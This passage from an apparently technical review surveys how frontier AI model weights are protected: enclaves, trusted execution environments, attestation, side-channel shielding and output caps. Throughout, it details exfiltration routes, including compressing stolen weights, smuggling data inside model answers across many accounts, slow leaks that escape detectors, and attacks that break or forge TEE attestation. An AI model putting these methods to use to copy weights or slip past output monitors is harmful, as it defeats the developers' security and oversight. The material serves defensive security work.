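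Inside the enclaves, the draft is stricter than RAND's report about which code can run on the weights. RAND would let approved researchers run arbitrary code if the company caps the output or isolates the room. Thiergart and colleagues allow only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed beforehand, and they prohibit interactive coding environments, where a researcher enters commands one at a time and sees each result before entering the next. A researcher who wanted to change one line of an experiment on the weights would have to submit the new version for testing. The rules are looser on the rest of the air-gapped network, where AI-written experiments can run without full human review in confined environments that have no direct access to the weights.

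The output limit is listed under SC-7(10), a control number from the US government's general catalogue of security controls. The original control requires organisations to prevent data theft and test their defences, and the methods it lists are mostly for detecting and filtering suspicious traffic. Thiergart and colleagues add a physical limit on the bandwidth out of each enclave. Detection remains useful, but they treat the physical limit as a cap that holds even when detection fails or an attacker evades it.

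They also state the assumption on which the whole approach depends, that "covered models are substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". Covered models are those a company has decided to protect at SL5. They write that the company needs other controls if the assumption fails, but do not specify which ones.

A company can keep the assumption true in several ways. It can move a system that needs a lot of data into the enclave, so that the data never crosses the boundary. It can send out summaries instead of full results, or remove the reasoning text that many models write before their final answer. The draft also suggests that a powerful model inside the enclave could send out only a general plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside would carry out in detail.

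Thiergart and colleagues write mainly for a company that is close to automating its own AI research and earns more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Their air-gapped network therefore contains nothing the public can reach. Excluding customers removes the largest flow of output, which makes a tight output limit much easier to accept, but it also means the draft offers little help to a company that wants to sell access to its most dangerous model. RAND, by contrast, expects SL5 companies to keep serving customers from sealed modules.

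Thiergart and colleagues set no figure for the bandwidth limit. They say only that a company should choose one based on the size of the model and the attackers it expects, so that theft would take unacceptably long. The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), still at version 0.1 after an update on 4 June, contains 43 controls and continues to list the bandwidth threshold as an open question.

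### The European Union's code

RAND's report and the task force's draft have no legal force of their own, but the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks their models pose. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers one way to meet those duties. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the chapter calls for "an adequate level of cybersecurity" throughout a model's life, to prevent unauthorised release, access or theft.

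According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch responsible-AI organisation, the appropriate measures depend on a stated "Security Goal". They include preventing unauthorised access to networks, protecting against insiders and protecting model parameters that the developer has not released. Limiting the last measure to unreleased parameters makes sense, because securing the developer's copy does not keep parameters secret once anyone can download them.

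The code is voluntary. Independent experts wrote it to help developers demonstrate compliance, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the international law firm Latham & Watkins. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) adds that a developer may show compliance by other suitable means. The duties themselves have been binding since 2 August 2025, and the institute gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can enforce them, for example by demanding information or recalling a model. A developer that rejects the code therefore breaks no law, but it has to convince the Commission that its own measures are sufficient. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the safety and security chapter may also shape expectations outside Europe as a minimum standard.

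### The requirements side by side

| Framework | Attacker | Access to weights and output | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | No direct reading; certified functions, arbitrary code with capped output (for example, under 1% of the weights a year), or an isolated network | Advisory benchmark |
| RAND, SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware cap on all continuous output (for example, 5% a year); simple special-purpose hardware at the boundary | Advisory benchmark |
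| RAND, SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated network with at most 50 GB a month leaving it, or sealed modules that hold the weights | Advisory benchmark; the modules do not yet exist |
| SL5 Task Force draft | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Enclaves inside an air-gapped network; only tested and signed code; physical bandwidth cap with no figure set | Draft, version 0.1 |
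| EU code | Thieves and insiders | Protection of unreleased parameters according to a stated Security Goal | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |

RAND's limit on outgoing data is looser at SL5 than in its SL4 example. For the 1 TB model, the SL4 example allows 50 GB a year, while SL5 allows 50 GB a month. That adds up to 600 GB a year, more than the entire model at 4 bits per parameter. The two limits are not directly comparable, because SL4 limits an automatic flow of data through cables, whereas at SL5 several people review each item before it leaves the isolated network. An SL5 company also has to keep all its SL4 controls. But the monthly limit is the same for a model of any size and would not by itself stop a patient thief who could get past the reviewers, so the isolated network's security depends more on the reviewers' judgement than on the cap.

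## How an enclave closes every other path to the weights

A cap on a model's answers doesn't protect the weights if a thief can take them by another route. The thief might copy the encrypted weight file from storage and then steal its key, or take over the computer that controls the AI accelerators (specialised chips, usually GPUs, that run the model). Someone inside the building might attach a device to that computer's memory or hide a transmitter in the server rack. An enclave has to block all these routes, so that data can leave only where the company measures and limits it.

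### One request, there and back

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), gives a reference design for serving a model from inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The design assumes that an attacker fully controls the machines around the TEE, including the computer it runs on and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. A company could place computers with TEEs inside a weight enclave and cap the output at the enclave's boundary.

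A user's question first reaches the service's front end, an ordinary server outside the enclave. In the simpler version of the design, the front end decrypts the question. In the stricter version, the user's software encrypts the question so that only the TEE can open it, and the front end forwards text it can't read. Either way, the front end can check the user's account and reject the request, but it never handles the weights. The question then crosses the enclave's boundary, where special hardware accepts only simple requests and limits what comes back. In the stricter version, which is better for users' privacy, this hardware can count the bytes in the answers but can't inspect their content.

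Inside the boundary, the question reaches the host, a computer whose main processor (CPU) provides the TEE. A program on the host, the loader, starts the TEE, and other programs carry its messages to and from storage, the key service and the users. These programs can read the encrypted weight file and can delay or drop messages, but the hardware keeps them out of the TEE's memory, along with the operating system, which can read almost everything on an ordinary computer. The TEE's only connection is a predefined tunnel to the host.

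The inference program in the TEE sends the question to the accelerator, which computes the answer, and the answer goes back to the user by the same route. The program and the accelerator both need the weights unencrypted. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on data that stays encrypted, would avoid this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't think it is mature enough for AI models. The design therefore limits the program and the accelerator to loading the model, running it and returning the output.

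The accelerator is a separate device, so the weights also need protection on their way to it. In the strongest arrangement the paper describes, the accelerator has its own TEE and decrypts the weights itself, while the CPU forwards data it can't decrypt. In another, the CPU's TEE decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator, so an attacker who breaks either TEE gets the weights. A company can also connect an accelerator without a TEE to the CPU's TEE. The weights then cross the connection unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure.

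### Releasing the key to the right program

The loader copies the encrypted weight file into the TEE, and the inference program requests the decryption key from a key service. Before releasing the key, the service uses attestation to check that the request comes from an approved program running on genuine hardware.

When the TEE starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software in it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The program generates a new public and private key, and the hardware signs a document containing the hash and the public key. The key service checks the signature, compares the hash with its list of approved programs, and uses the public key to encrypt the key for the weights. Only the TEE has the matching private key, so the programs that carry the reply can't decrypt it. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, has published a standard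 in which the exchange begins with a single-use challenge, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026). The challenge stops an attacker from reusing an old document.

NVIDIA includes the GPU in this check. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* explains that each Blackwell GPU contains a private signing key from the factory. The model's owner can release the model's key only after a verification service examines the GPU's signed report together with the measurements from the CPU's TEE. The check typically happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay individual requests. In NVIDIA's own benchmarks, protected inference reached up to 98% of normal speed, so speed may no longer be a strong argument against confidential computing.

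### Checking the code

Attestation identifies the code that the TEE loaded but can't show that the code is correct, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's TEE technology, points out. If an approved program has a flaw that exposes the weights, the key service will still give it the key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the model's owner and the company that runs the machines to be able to inspect the program's source code. But an attacker who controls the server that turns this code into a runnable program can still add malicious code during the build. One solution is a reproducible build, in which two parties build the program separately and check that the results are identical. Pattern Labs and Anthropic, like RAND, also advise using as little outside software as possible.

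Old versions of the program are also dangerous, because their signatures remain valid after the company finds a flaw and releases a corrected version. Unless the key service stops accepting the old version, a thief can start it, receive the key and use the flaw to read the weights.

A harder problem is that approved operations can leak the weights in combination. An accelerator runs many small programs called kernels. For example, one kernel might copy a block of weights into working memory, and another might send a block of working memory out as an answer. The model needs both, but together they could send out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues report that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. They mention Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator's firmware also verifies the sequence of tasks. Alternatively, a company could merge many operations into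 a few large kernels and verify that these can't leak data alone or together. This wouldn't require the chip maker's help, but it would make the software more complicated. Until one of these methods is ready, a company needs an output cap even around code it has tested and signed.

### Why the key is the weak point

Encrypting the 1 TB model reduces what must be kept secret from 8 trillion bits to the 256 bits of a typical key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept that the company may keep the encrypted weights in less secure places, such as cloud storage. A thief who breaks in there can copy the whole terabyte without sending anything through the enclave's capped output, and then needs only the key to decrypt it.

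No practical output cap can stop the theft of a key that small, since a 1,000-token answer can hold about 140 of them. The thief can also keep the encrypted file and wait for a break-in at the key service or for a computer that can break the encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this "harvest now, decrypt later" attack among the risks of their design.

The security of the weights therefore depends heavily on where the key service runs. The most convenient option is the cloud provider's own key service, but a thief who takes over the company's administrator account there can edit the access rules and decrypt the weights. A key server on the company's own machine avoids this risk, but the company then has to build it securely, check attestation documents correctly and protect the connection to the TEE. The key service can also run inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern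 Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this. It is difficult on some current systems because their TEEs have no permanent storage, and a key held only in memory would be lost in a restart.

A good key service, like a hardware security module, uses the key without showing it to anyone. Permission to use a key is easier to monitor and withdraw than knowledge of it. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline except when a TEE needs to load the weights. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorise operations involving the keys, and suggest enforcing this by splitting a secret so that neither person has all of it. They also want each accelerator to store its keys in a separate secure component that the host can't access.

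Replacing the key doesn't make a stolen file safe, because the old key still opens it. The company also has to destroy every copy of the old key. A more reliable precaution is to keep the encrypted file inside the isolated network, as if it were the unencrypted weights. A thief would then have to get both the key and a terabyte of data past the boundary, so the output cap would again protect the weights. The company would give up cheap cloud storage, which seems a minor loss for a model that needs SL4 or SL5 protection.

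Attestation may have a weakness. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into a protocol for connecting to TEEs. An attacker can divert a connection so that the client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. A key service that used this protocol might send the key to a compromised machine.

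### One-way links and single-purpose hardware

The designs so far add protection to general-purpose computers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) instead proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for protecting trained models and running inference on them. Each facility is divided into strictly separate partitions and uses data diodes and formally verified protocols to protect the weights, algorithms and users' data. With these partitions, a break-in where requests are handled need not expose the weights.

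A data diode can be an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Software can't reverse it because the receiving end has no transmitter. Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, describe a terminal that runs a model locally, receives data through a one-way link and has no return path to any network. They argue formally that this removes some threats, but only for the kind of attacker they define. They have applied for a patent on parts of the design. The one-way link prevents the terminal from leaking weights through it, but also from sending answers to a remote user.

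A data centre with remote users would need a second diode for the answers. The company could then put its output cap on that link alone. The incoming diode would also remove acknowledgements, whereas the Naval Research Laboratory's Pump could only blur their timing. Without them, the sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so it has to send extra data to allow for errors.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design meets an exact specification. Engineers might prove that the partition that holds the weights can never send a message longer than a fixed maximum, whatever requests it receives. The proof covers only what the specification describes. A message of the permitted length could still contain pieces of the weights, and a proof about messages doesn't cover radio signals from the hardware.

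RAND wants such facilities to have as few features as possible, and its design method covers everything from the initial concept to the circuits. It argues that companies could build them now with proven technologies, and it recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes. But it acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use, and it recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

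In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), Comer, who works at RAND, and Young made similar choices when they applied a safety-engineering method to protecting an AI data centre from a state. They chose fixed software, no networking, custom equipment, restricted physical inputs and few people on site, and accepted that the service would be slow and intermittent. They concluded that adding controls to general-purpose systems "has limited upside".

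RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for boundary hardware that can't run arbitrary programs. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes applying the same principle to the accelerator, using a chip with a small set of instructions for inference and no general-purpose commands that an attacker could use to copy the weights. This design would also make it harder to combine approved operations for misuse. The chip would also have to resist physical attack, and the agenda cites estimates that developing tamper resistance against the most capable states will take 18 months to four years, so companies will probably have to rely on commercial TEEs for the next few years.

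### Attacks on commercial TEEs

Researchers broke the leading commercial TEEs several times in 2025 and 2026. Three attacks from 2025, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, each used a device placed between the processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reports that the first two worked only on older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on DDR5 and therefore on Intel's and AMD's latest TEEs. *TEE Anchor* (2026) attributes Battering RAM and TEE.fail largely to how these processors encrypt memory: the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. Fixing this requires new processor hardware.

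TEE.fail also broke the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, because NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on the CPU's TEE. Thiergart and colleagues criticise this dependence. They write that Blackwell GPUs rely on the CPU's TEE to isolate memory and verify code, and they want the accelerator to control both itself.

In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed another physical attack. It uses a device that makes a server's memory silently ignore new data, so the processor keeps using old data. Intel's and AMD's encryption doesn't detect this because it can't check that data is current. On Intel's TDX, the researchers gained full control of protected virtual machines and forged attestation documents, while the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP was more limited. The device costs under $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing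 defenses*, and the attacker needs both brief physical access and control of the server's software.

Intel and AMD responded to these attacks that their products aren't designed to withstand physical access. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its reply to TEE.fail, states that the company plans no mitigations for this reason. This may be reasonable for a product that mainly protects cloud customers from remote attackers, but frontier weights also need protection from physical attacks, because a state might recruit a technician inside the data centre.

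Other attacks need no physical access. Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked in April 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that it gives a malicious host full access to the memory of AMD's protected virtual machines. AMD acknowledged the flaw and listed firmware updates. In September, *Mior* (2026) presented another software-only attack on the same technology that lets a malicious host read protected memory and forge attestation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes using software to extract a root secret behind the attestation keys of EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor. These attacks are arguably worse for an enclave than the physical ones, because an intruder who already controls the host, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume, may not need an accomplice in the building.

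*TEE Anchor* observes that machines in closely guarded places such as data centres are better protected against physical attacks. But guards protect only the company's own machines. A thief could buy a processor of the same type, extract its signing key at home and use it to forge an attestation document. Help Net Security notes that a valid signature doesn't reveal whether an attacker has already taken the signing key from the hardware. The key service should therefore accept only chips that the company has installed and registered itself. Thiergart and colleagues require each accelerator in an enclave to have a unique identity, which would make it possible to register them individually. They also require two authorised people to be present in the protected areas at all times. De Meulemeester and colleagues say their device takes only minutes to install, so both measures are important.

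### Signals through air, metal and water

Even a perfect TEE on an isolated network emits signals. Memory chips give off radio waves, and changes in a processor's workload alter the current in its power cable. A thief who has tampered with the software or hidden a device in a server can use these effects to send data. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, surveys published experiments with such channels in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). The table shows how long some of these channels would take to leak the 1 TB model.

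| Channel | Rate in experiments | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration through 6 cm of steel | 17 million bits per second | 5 days |
| Radio waves from ordinary memory chips, at very short range | 300,000 bits per second | 10 months |
| Ultrasound through 6 m of air | 180,000 bits per second | 17 months |
| Radio waves from ordinary memory chips, through 15 cm of concrete | 100,000 bits per second | 2.5 years |
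| Power cable, using only software | 1,000 bits per second | 250 years |
| Magnetic signal through a metal cage, at 1.5 m | 40 bits per second | 6,300 years |

The vibration and ultrasound experiments used special transmitters, which an inspector could find. The radio and power-cable channels need no extra hardware on the sending side, so MIRI would deal with those first.

MIRI's approach is to accept a leak of a few thousand bits per second, because trying to stop every signal would cost much more. At 5,000 bits per second, a model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each would take more than three years to leak, and the 1 TB model would take about 51 years. If a tenth of the 1 TB model were enough for a usable copy, as RAND advises assuming, it would take five years. These times assume that the limit covers the whole site, not each group of servers.

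To calculate how much shielding this requires, MIRI uses the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the channel's capacity in bits per second, B is the range of frequencies it can use, and S/N is the signal strength divided by the noise strength. To limit a one-gigahertz-wide channel to 1,000 bits per second, a defender has to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Metal enclosures weaken the signal, and jammers add noise. Sensors and inspections also force the thief to use a weaker signal to avoid discovery.

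Each kind of channel needs its own barrier. MIRI suggests sheet metal around groups of racks, filters on power cables, and vibration-damping supports under the racks. The cooling water can fall through open air into a tank to stop sound and electrical signals from travelling through it. At the edge of the enclosure, the defender's own equipment can convert light from the optical fibres into electrical signals and back, which removes anything hidden in the light. MIRI estimates that materials for eight racks would cost between $35,000 and $150,000, at most about 0.5% of the price of the racks. Guards and inspections would cost extra.

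These figures come from a three-week literature study, and MIRI recommends building and attacking a prototype before anyone relies on the design. MIRI was also thinking of a different situation, in which inspectors check whether a country is obeying an AI treaty. The country that owns the data centre loses if the inspectors catch it cheating once, so it has to be very cautious. A spy agency might care less about getting caught. But stealing a terabyte at this rate would take years, and the company could stop the leak whenever it discovered it, so the thief would also have to stay hidden.

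This kind of limit doesn't protect the keys. Thiergart and colleagues call for stricter shielding, including metal enclosures around the racks that meet a US National Security Agency specification. MIRI notes that some such enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion in tests, but AI racks need openings for air, power and optical fibres, which make that level hard to reach.

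## Setting and enforcing a limit on output

When an enclave works as intended, the only large way out for the weights is the boundary where answers leave. The developer has to decide how much data may cross it, and that depends on how long a thief would need to copy the model:

time to copy = effective size ÷ output rate the thief can use

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, split both quantities into parts. They consider a thief who has taken over a server and smuggles the weights out inside the model's answers:

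T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

T is the time in days. M is the size of the weights in bits, and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, N is the number of user accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of those bits that can carry stolen data.

Brown and colleagues give the example of a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each. They assume that the thief controls 200,000 of 100 million accounts, that each account receives ten pages of text a day (240,000 bits), and that a tenth of this text can carry stolen data. Copying the uncompressed model then takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. If the thief can compress the weights to 1/32 of their size, it takes 188 days. With one image per account per day, copying the compressed model takes less than four days, and with half an hour of video per account, copying even the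 uncompressed model takes under four hours. They therefore suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images and sound, so that the link out of its servers only needs enough bandwidth for the language model's own output.

A limit on each user isn't enough, because total output also grows with the number of accounts, N. One of RAND's SL3 measures is a limit on requests from the same account, and RAND says that extracting the weights would probably take months even at 100 tokens per second. That estimate is far too pessimistic for a single account. A token from a vocabulary of 160,000, like Kimi K3's, carries at most about 17 bits, so extracting 1 TB at that rate would take almost 150 years. But a thief with 1,000 accounts would need less than two months.

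Using more links or sites also multiplies the rate, because a thief can send a different part of the file through each one. RAND's SL4 limit covers all connections from one protected setup, but a company may have several setups, each with its own copy of the weights. If ten data centres each sent out a different 5% of the weights in a year, a thief could get half the model. The thief would have to break into all ten, but they probably run the same software and have the same flaws. A company should therefore set one limit for all copies of a model and divide it among the sites.

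### RAND's limits on a 1 TB model

The table applies RAND's example limits to the 1 TB model. The last column follows RAND's advice to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the model's size in memory.

| RAND's example | Average rate | Output per year | Time for 1 TB | Time for 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: 400 KB an hour from one server | 890 bits per second | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 29 years |
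| SL3: 1% of the weights a year | 2,500 bits per second | 10 GB | 100 years | 10 years |
| SL4: 5% of the weights a year | 12,700 bits per second | 50 GB | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL3: 50 researchers with 1 GB a month each | 152,000 bits per second | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |
| SL5: 50 GB a month from the isolated network | 152,000 bits per second | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |

RAND's three SL3 examples are inconsistent with one another. Fifty researchers who used their full quotas would take out 60 times as much as the 1% limit allows. Even one researcher's quota, 12 GB a year or 1 GB a month, exceeds that limit. The server in the first row could not deliver that quota, since it sends out only about 290 MB a month.

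RAND argues that theft through the quotas would take long enough to be less feasible or useful, even if several researchers used their full quotas for it. This is true of one dishonest researcher, who would need more than eight years to take out 100 GB. The argument is much less convincing for an intruder who takes over the system that manages the quotas, because he could use all fifty and finish in only two months.

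If fifty researchers shared the 1% limit, each would get about 550 KB a day, enough for about 120 answers of 750 words. This would hardly affect someone who only reads results, but someone downloading large tables of numbers for analysis would quickly reach the limit. The 1% limit therefore seems workable for fifty people only if they do most of their analysis inside the enclave.

### How small a usable copy can be

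An effective size of 100 GB means 0.8 bits for each of the model's trillion parameters. A thief could approach this size by storing each parameter less precisely, leaving some parameters out, or compressing the file so heavily that the model needs repair afterwards.

Rounding to 4 bits reduces the running example only to 500 GB, so the thief would also need one of the other methods. Leaving parameters out works best on mixture-of-experts models. Engineers remove parts of such models to save memory, and their results indicate what a thief could leave behind. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that six models kept 91% to 98% of their performance after losing a quarter of the neurons in their experts. After losing half, four kept 83% to 88% and the other two kept 61% and 66%. In *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language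 models*, Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) removed whole experts from models of up to 122 billion parameters and describe the loss as minimal.

Benchmarks may make such copies look better than they are. *Prune, Don't Merge* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) compared two ways of removing a quarter of the experts from a 30-billion-parameter model, deleting experts and merging them. The results were within a point of each other on standard benchmarks. But when the models had to write texts for a web-hosting company, deleting experts preserved 93.6% of the quality and merging them only 62.5%.

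The quarter of a model that worried RAND would probably make a poor general-purpose copy today, given how much some models lose when half of their expert neurons are removed. However, these scores are averages over many tasks, and a thief who wanted only the model's hacking skills might accept losing its other abilities. Removing half of the parameters and storing the rest at 4 bits each would reduce the running example to about 250 GB, if combining the two methods causes no further damage.

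Brown and colleagues studied the third method. Developers who compress a model want it to run quickly afterwards, which limits how far they can compress it. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later, using much less computing power than training a new model would take. To test how much this helps, the researchers compressed Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters, to three sizes. They then trained each copy on a billion tokens, about 0.01% as many as the original model was trained on. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, and prediction loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

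The last two columns of the table apply the same number of bits per parameter to a trillion-parameter model, under RAND's SL4 limit of 50 GB a year.

| Bits per parameter | MMLU score | Prediction loss | Size of a trillion-parameter model | Time at 50 GB a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 56.5% | 3.28 | 2 TB | 40 years |
| 2.03 | 55.5% | 3.33 | 254 GB | 5 years |
| 1.15 | 54.9% | 3.69 | 144 GB | 2.9 years |
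| 0.58 | 48.4% | 4.27 | 73 GB | 17 months |

The same model scored no better than chance when compressed to 1.15 bits with AQLM, a leading compression method for models that have to run efficiently. A model with random weights also scored no better than chance after the same repair training, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed weights rather than come from the training.

The 1.15-bit result is a 14-fold compression from 16 bits. The exam score barely fell, but the prediction loss rose by 0.41, which means the repaired model gave the correct next token about a third less probability, on average, than the original did. Brown and colleagues are therefore somewhat generous in describing the result as 16-fold compression without reduced performance. The larger Qwen2-7B did worse, with its score falling from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits and to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits. Its repair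 training was much shorter, at 50 million tokens, and longer training might have closed some of this gap.

The most alarming figure, 160-fold compression, has the weakest support. It comes from Llama-3-70B, whose compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals down to 0.1 bits per parameter. The researchers didn't run full evaluations on this model, and small errors in the weights don't guarantee a model that works. If the running example could be compressed this much and still work, its effective size would be 12.5 GB, which a thief could extract in three months under the SL4 limit. The researchers also found signs that larger models are easier to compress, which would help the thief because frontier models are much larger than any they tested.

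RAND's tenfold discount works out to 0.8 bits per parameter, which is between the sizes of the two smallest copies of Qwen2-1.5B. It was a good guess for 2024, but the smallest copy, at 0.58 bits, still kept most of the model's exam score. RAND itself preferred "even larger discounts", and a cautious developer might now assume that the 1 TB model could be compressed to 50 GB or less. The limit would then have to be 5 GB a year to keep the copying time at ten years.

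### Changing the weights to make theft harder

A developer could also try to increase the effective size of the weights. Brown and colleagues trained a model with a penalty that made its weights less correlated, and therefore harder to compress. This increased the compressed size by 3% to 10%, which would add at most about ten weeks to a theft that would otherwise take two years. Lowering the output cap by a tenth would achieve the same result more simply.

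Another defence is to rearrange the weights at regular intervals, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces copied before and after a rearrangement don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could partly reverse this. They recovered useful weights from one layer with little computing, but recovering a complete model this way seemed much harder. The defence may therefore be worth having as an extra obstacle, but a developer shouldn't set a higher cap because of it.

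They consider watermarking the most promising of their defences. The developer hides a 128-bit message in a copy of the weights to record when and where that copy was in use. Adding the message to a layer takes a tenth of a second, and it remained fully readable after some further training. They didn't test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. A watermark can help the developer identify a stolen copy and find out which data centre it came from, but it doesn't slow down the theft.

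### What a cap buys

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic guarantee of a cap: if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the method of attack. The cap prevents theft only if it is low enough that copying the weights takes longer than they need protection. A higher cap can still give the developer time to notice the thief.

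Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance p of detecting the thief on any day, so a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. With p at 0.1%, the uncompressed theft in their first example takes 6,000 days and succeeds about once in 400 attempts. With compression, it takes 188 days and succeeds 83% of the time.

The same formula shows how much the SL4 limit depends on good monitoring. If the effective size is 100 GB and 50 GB may leave each year, the thief needs about 730 days. With a 0.1% chance of detection each day, he has a 48% chance of finishing undetected. With a 1% daily chance of detection, he has less than a 0.1% chance. Lowering the cap to 10 GB a year without improving detection would leave him a chance of about 3%. When the daily chance of detection, p, is small, the result depends almost entirely on p times the number of days, T, so raising p tenfold helps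 about as much as lowering the cap tenfold. A developer that needs a high cap to serve customers can therefore compensate, at least in part, with better monitoring.

Nobody knows the real value of p, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that it should rise when the thief sends more. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post about Rinberg and colleagues' work, argues that this forces a thief to choose between speed and stealth. A thief who can take the whole model at once and no longer cares about getting caught doesn't face that choice. A cap prevents the thief from taking the model all at once, which may be its greatest benefit.

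A thief usually can't use the whole cap either, according to *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He would have to generate a lot of fake traffic for a long time or hide data in answers to real customers, who may notice if the answers get worse. Redwood guessed that there was a 25% chance that limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

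Developers can further reduce the thief's share of the output by checking whether the model would have produced each answer. According to *how would you steal model weights out of a datacenter*, such checks can reduce the data a thief can hide to about 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, with about one false alarm in 10,000. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adds a rule that every message leaving the enclave must match a request that came in. Malware inside the enclave then can't send data unprompted, so the thief needs an outside account, which the developer can identify and close.

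Very slow leaks can escape these checks. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test that a developer can repeat after every answer without accumulating false alarms. Within 250 answers, the test failed to detect some attacks that sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief would need about 270 trillion tokens to copy 1 TB, but could send a 256-bit key in nine answers of 1,000 tokens each.

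Detecting a theft also doesn't recover the data already taken. If a developer stops a theft halfway, the thief still has half the file and needs only the other half from the next break-in. The developer should subtract the stolen amount from the model's remaining output budget, or lower the cap.

### Software quotas, network devices and narrow cables

A limit also has to survive an attack on the system that enforces it. The cheapest option is a software quota on the server. *SNAS* (2026), a security design for running untrusted programs, uses a small program in the server's operating system to set the earliest time each data packet may leave. The untrusted program can't change this schedule, but an intruder who controls the operating system can. The limit also applies to each machine separately, so the total allowed output grows with the number of machines. Software quotas are useful against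 a dishonest researcher with an ordinary account, but they offer little protection against a state that has taken over the server.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) shows in practice how software limits fail. Sarbakysh and Moskvin worked with MIRI on a related problem, checking that a country uses its AI chips to run models and not to train new ones. Training requires much more communication between machines, so limiting the links between them could make it impractically slow. They built a monitor for two servers with four GPUs in total and tested it on both training and running models. The monitor also caught DiLoCo, a training method in which machines communicate rarely, which reduced the traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB.

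They nevertheless call their software "trivially spoofable", because whoever owns the servers also controls the measurements. The monitor took a reading every 15 seconds, so a cheater could send data between readings until the total passed 2 GB in an hour, which set off a second alarm. It also covered only the main connections, not others such as the separate network that administrators use to manage the servers. A hard rate limit avoids the gap between readings because it restricts traffic at every moment.

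The proposed limit of one megabyte per second would be far too high to protect weights. It would stop a large training run, but 1 TB could pass through in under 12 days. Enclave designers can learn more from the practical failures the work lists than from its numbers.

A separate device on the network is harder to tamper with because an intruder on the server doesn't control it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention a prototype by Amodo that limits bandwidth with data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors. A device can also add up the traffic from many servers and enforce a total for the day or the year. It can let unused allowance build up to a fixed maximum, so a busy hour doesn't interrupt the service. But the device runs software too, and a thief may find a flaw in it or steal an administrator's password. RAND requires that boundary hardware at SL4 not run arbitrary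 code, which is meant to reduce this risk.

Redwood Research also suggests using several independent counters. An optical splitter on the outgoing cable would send a copy of the signal to each counter, and some counters would use chips from different manufacturers in case one supplier had built in a back door. The counters don't need an internet connection because staff can read the totals from a display. A counter can't stop the output, so someone has to disconnect the cable when the totals are too high.

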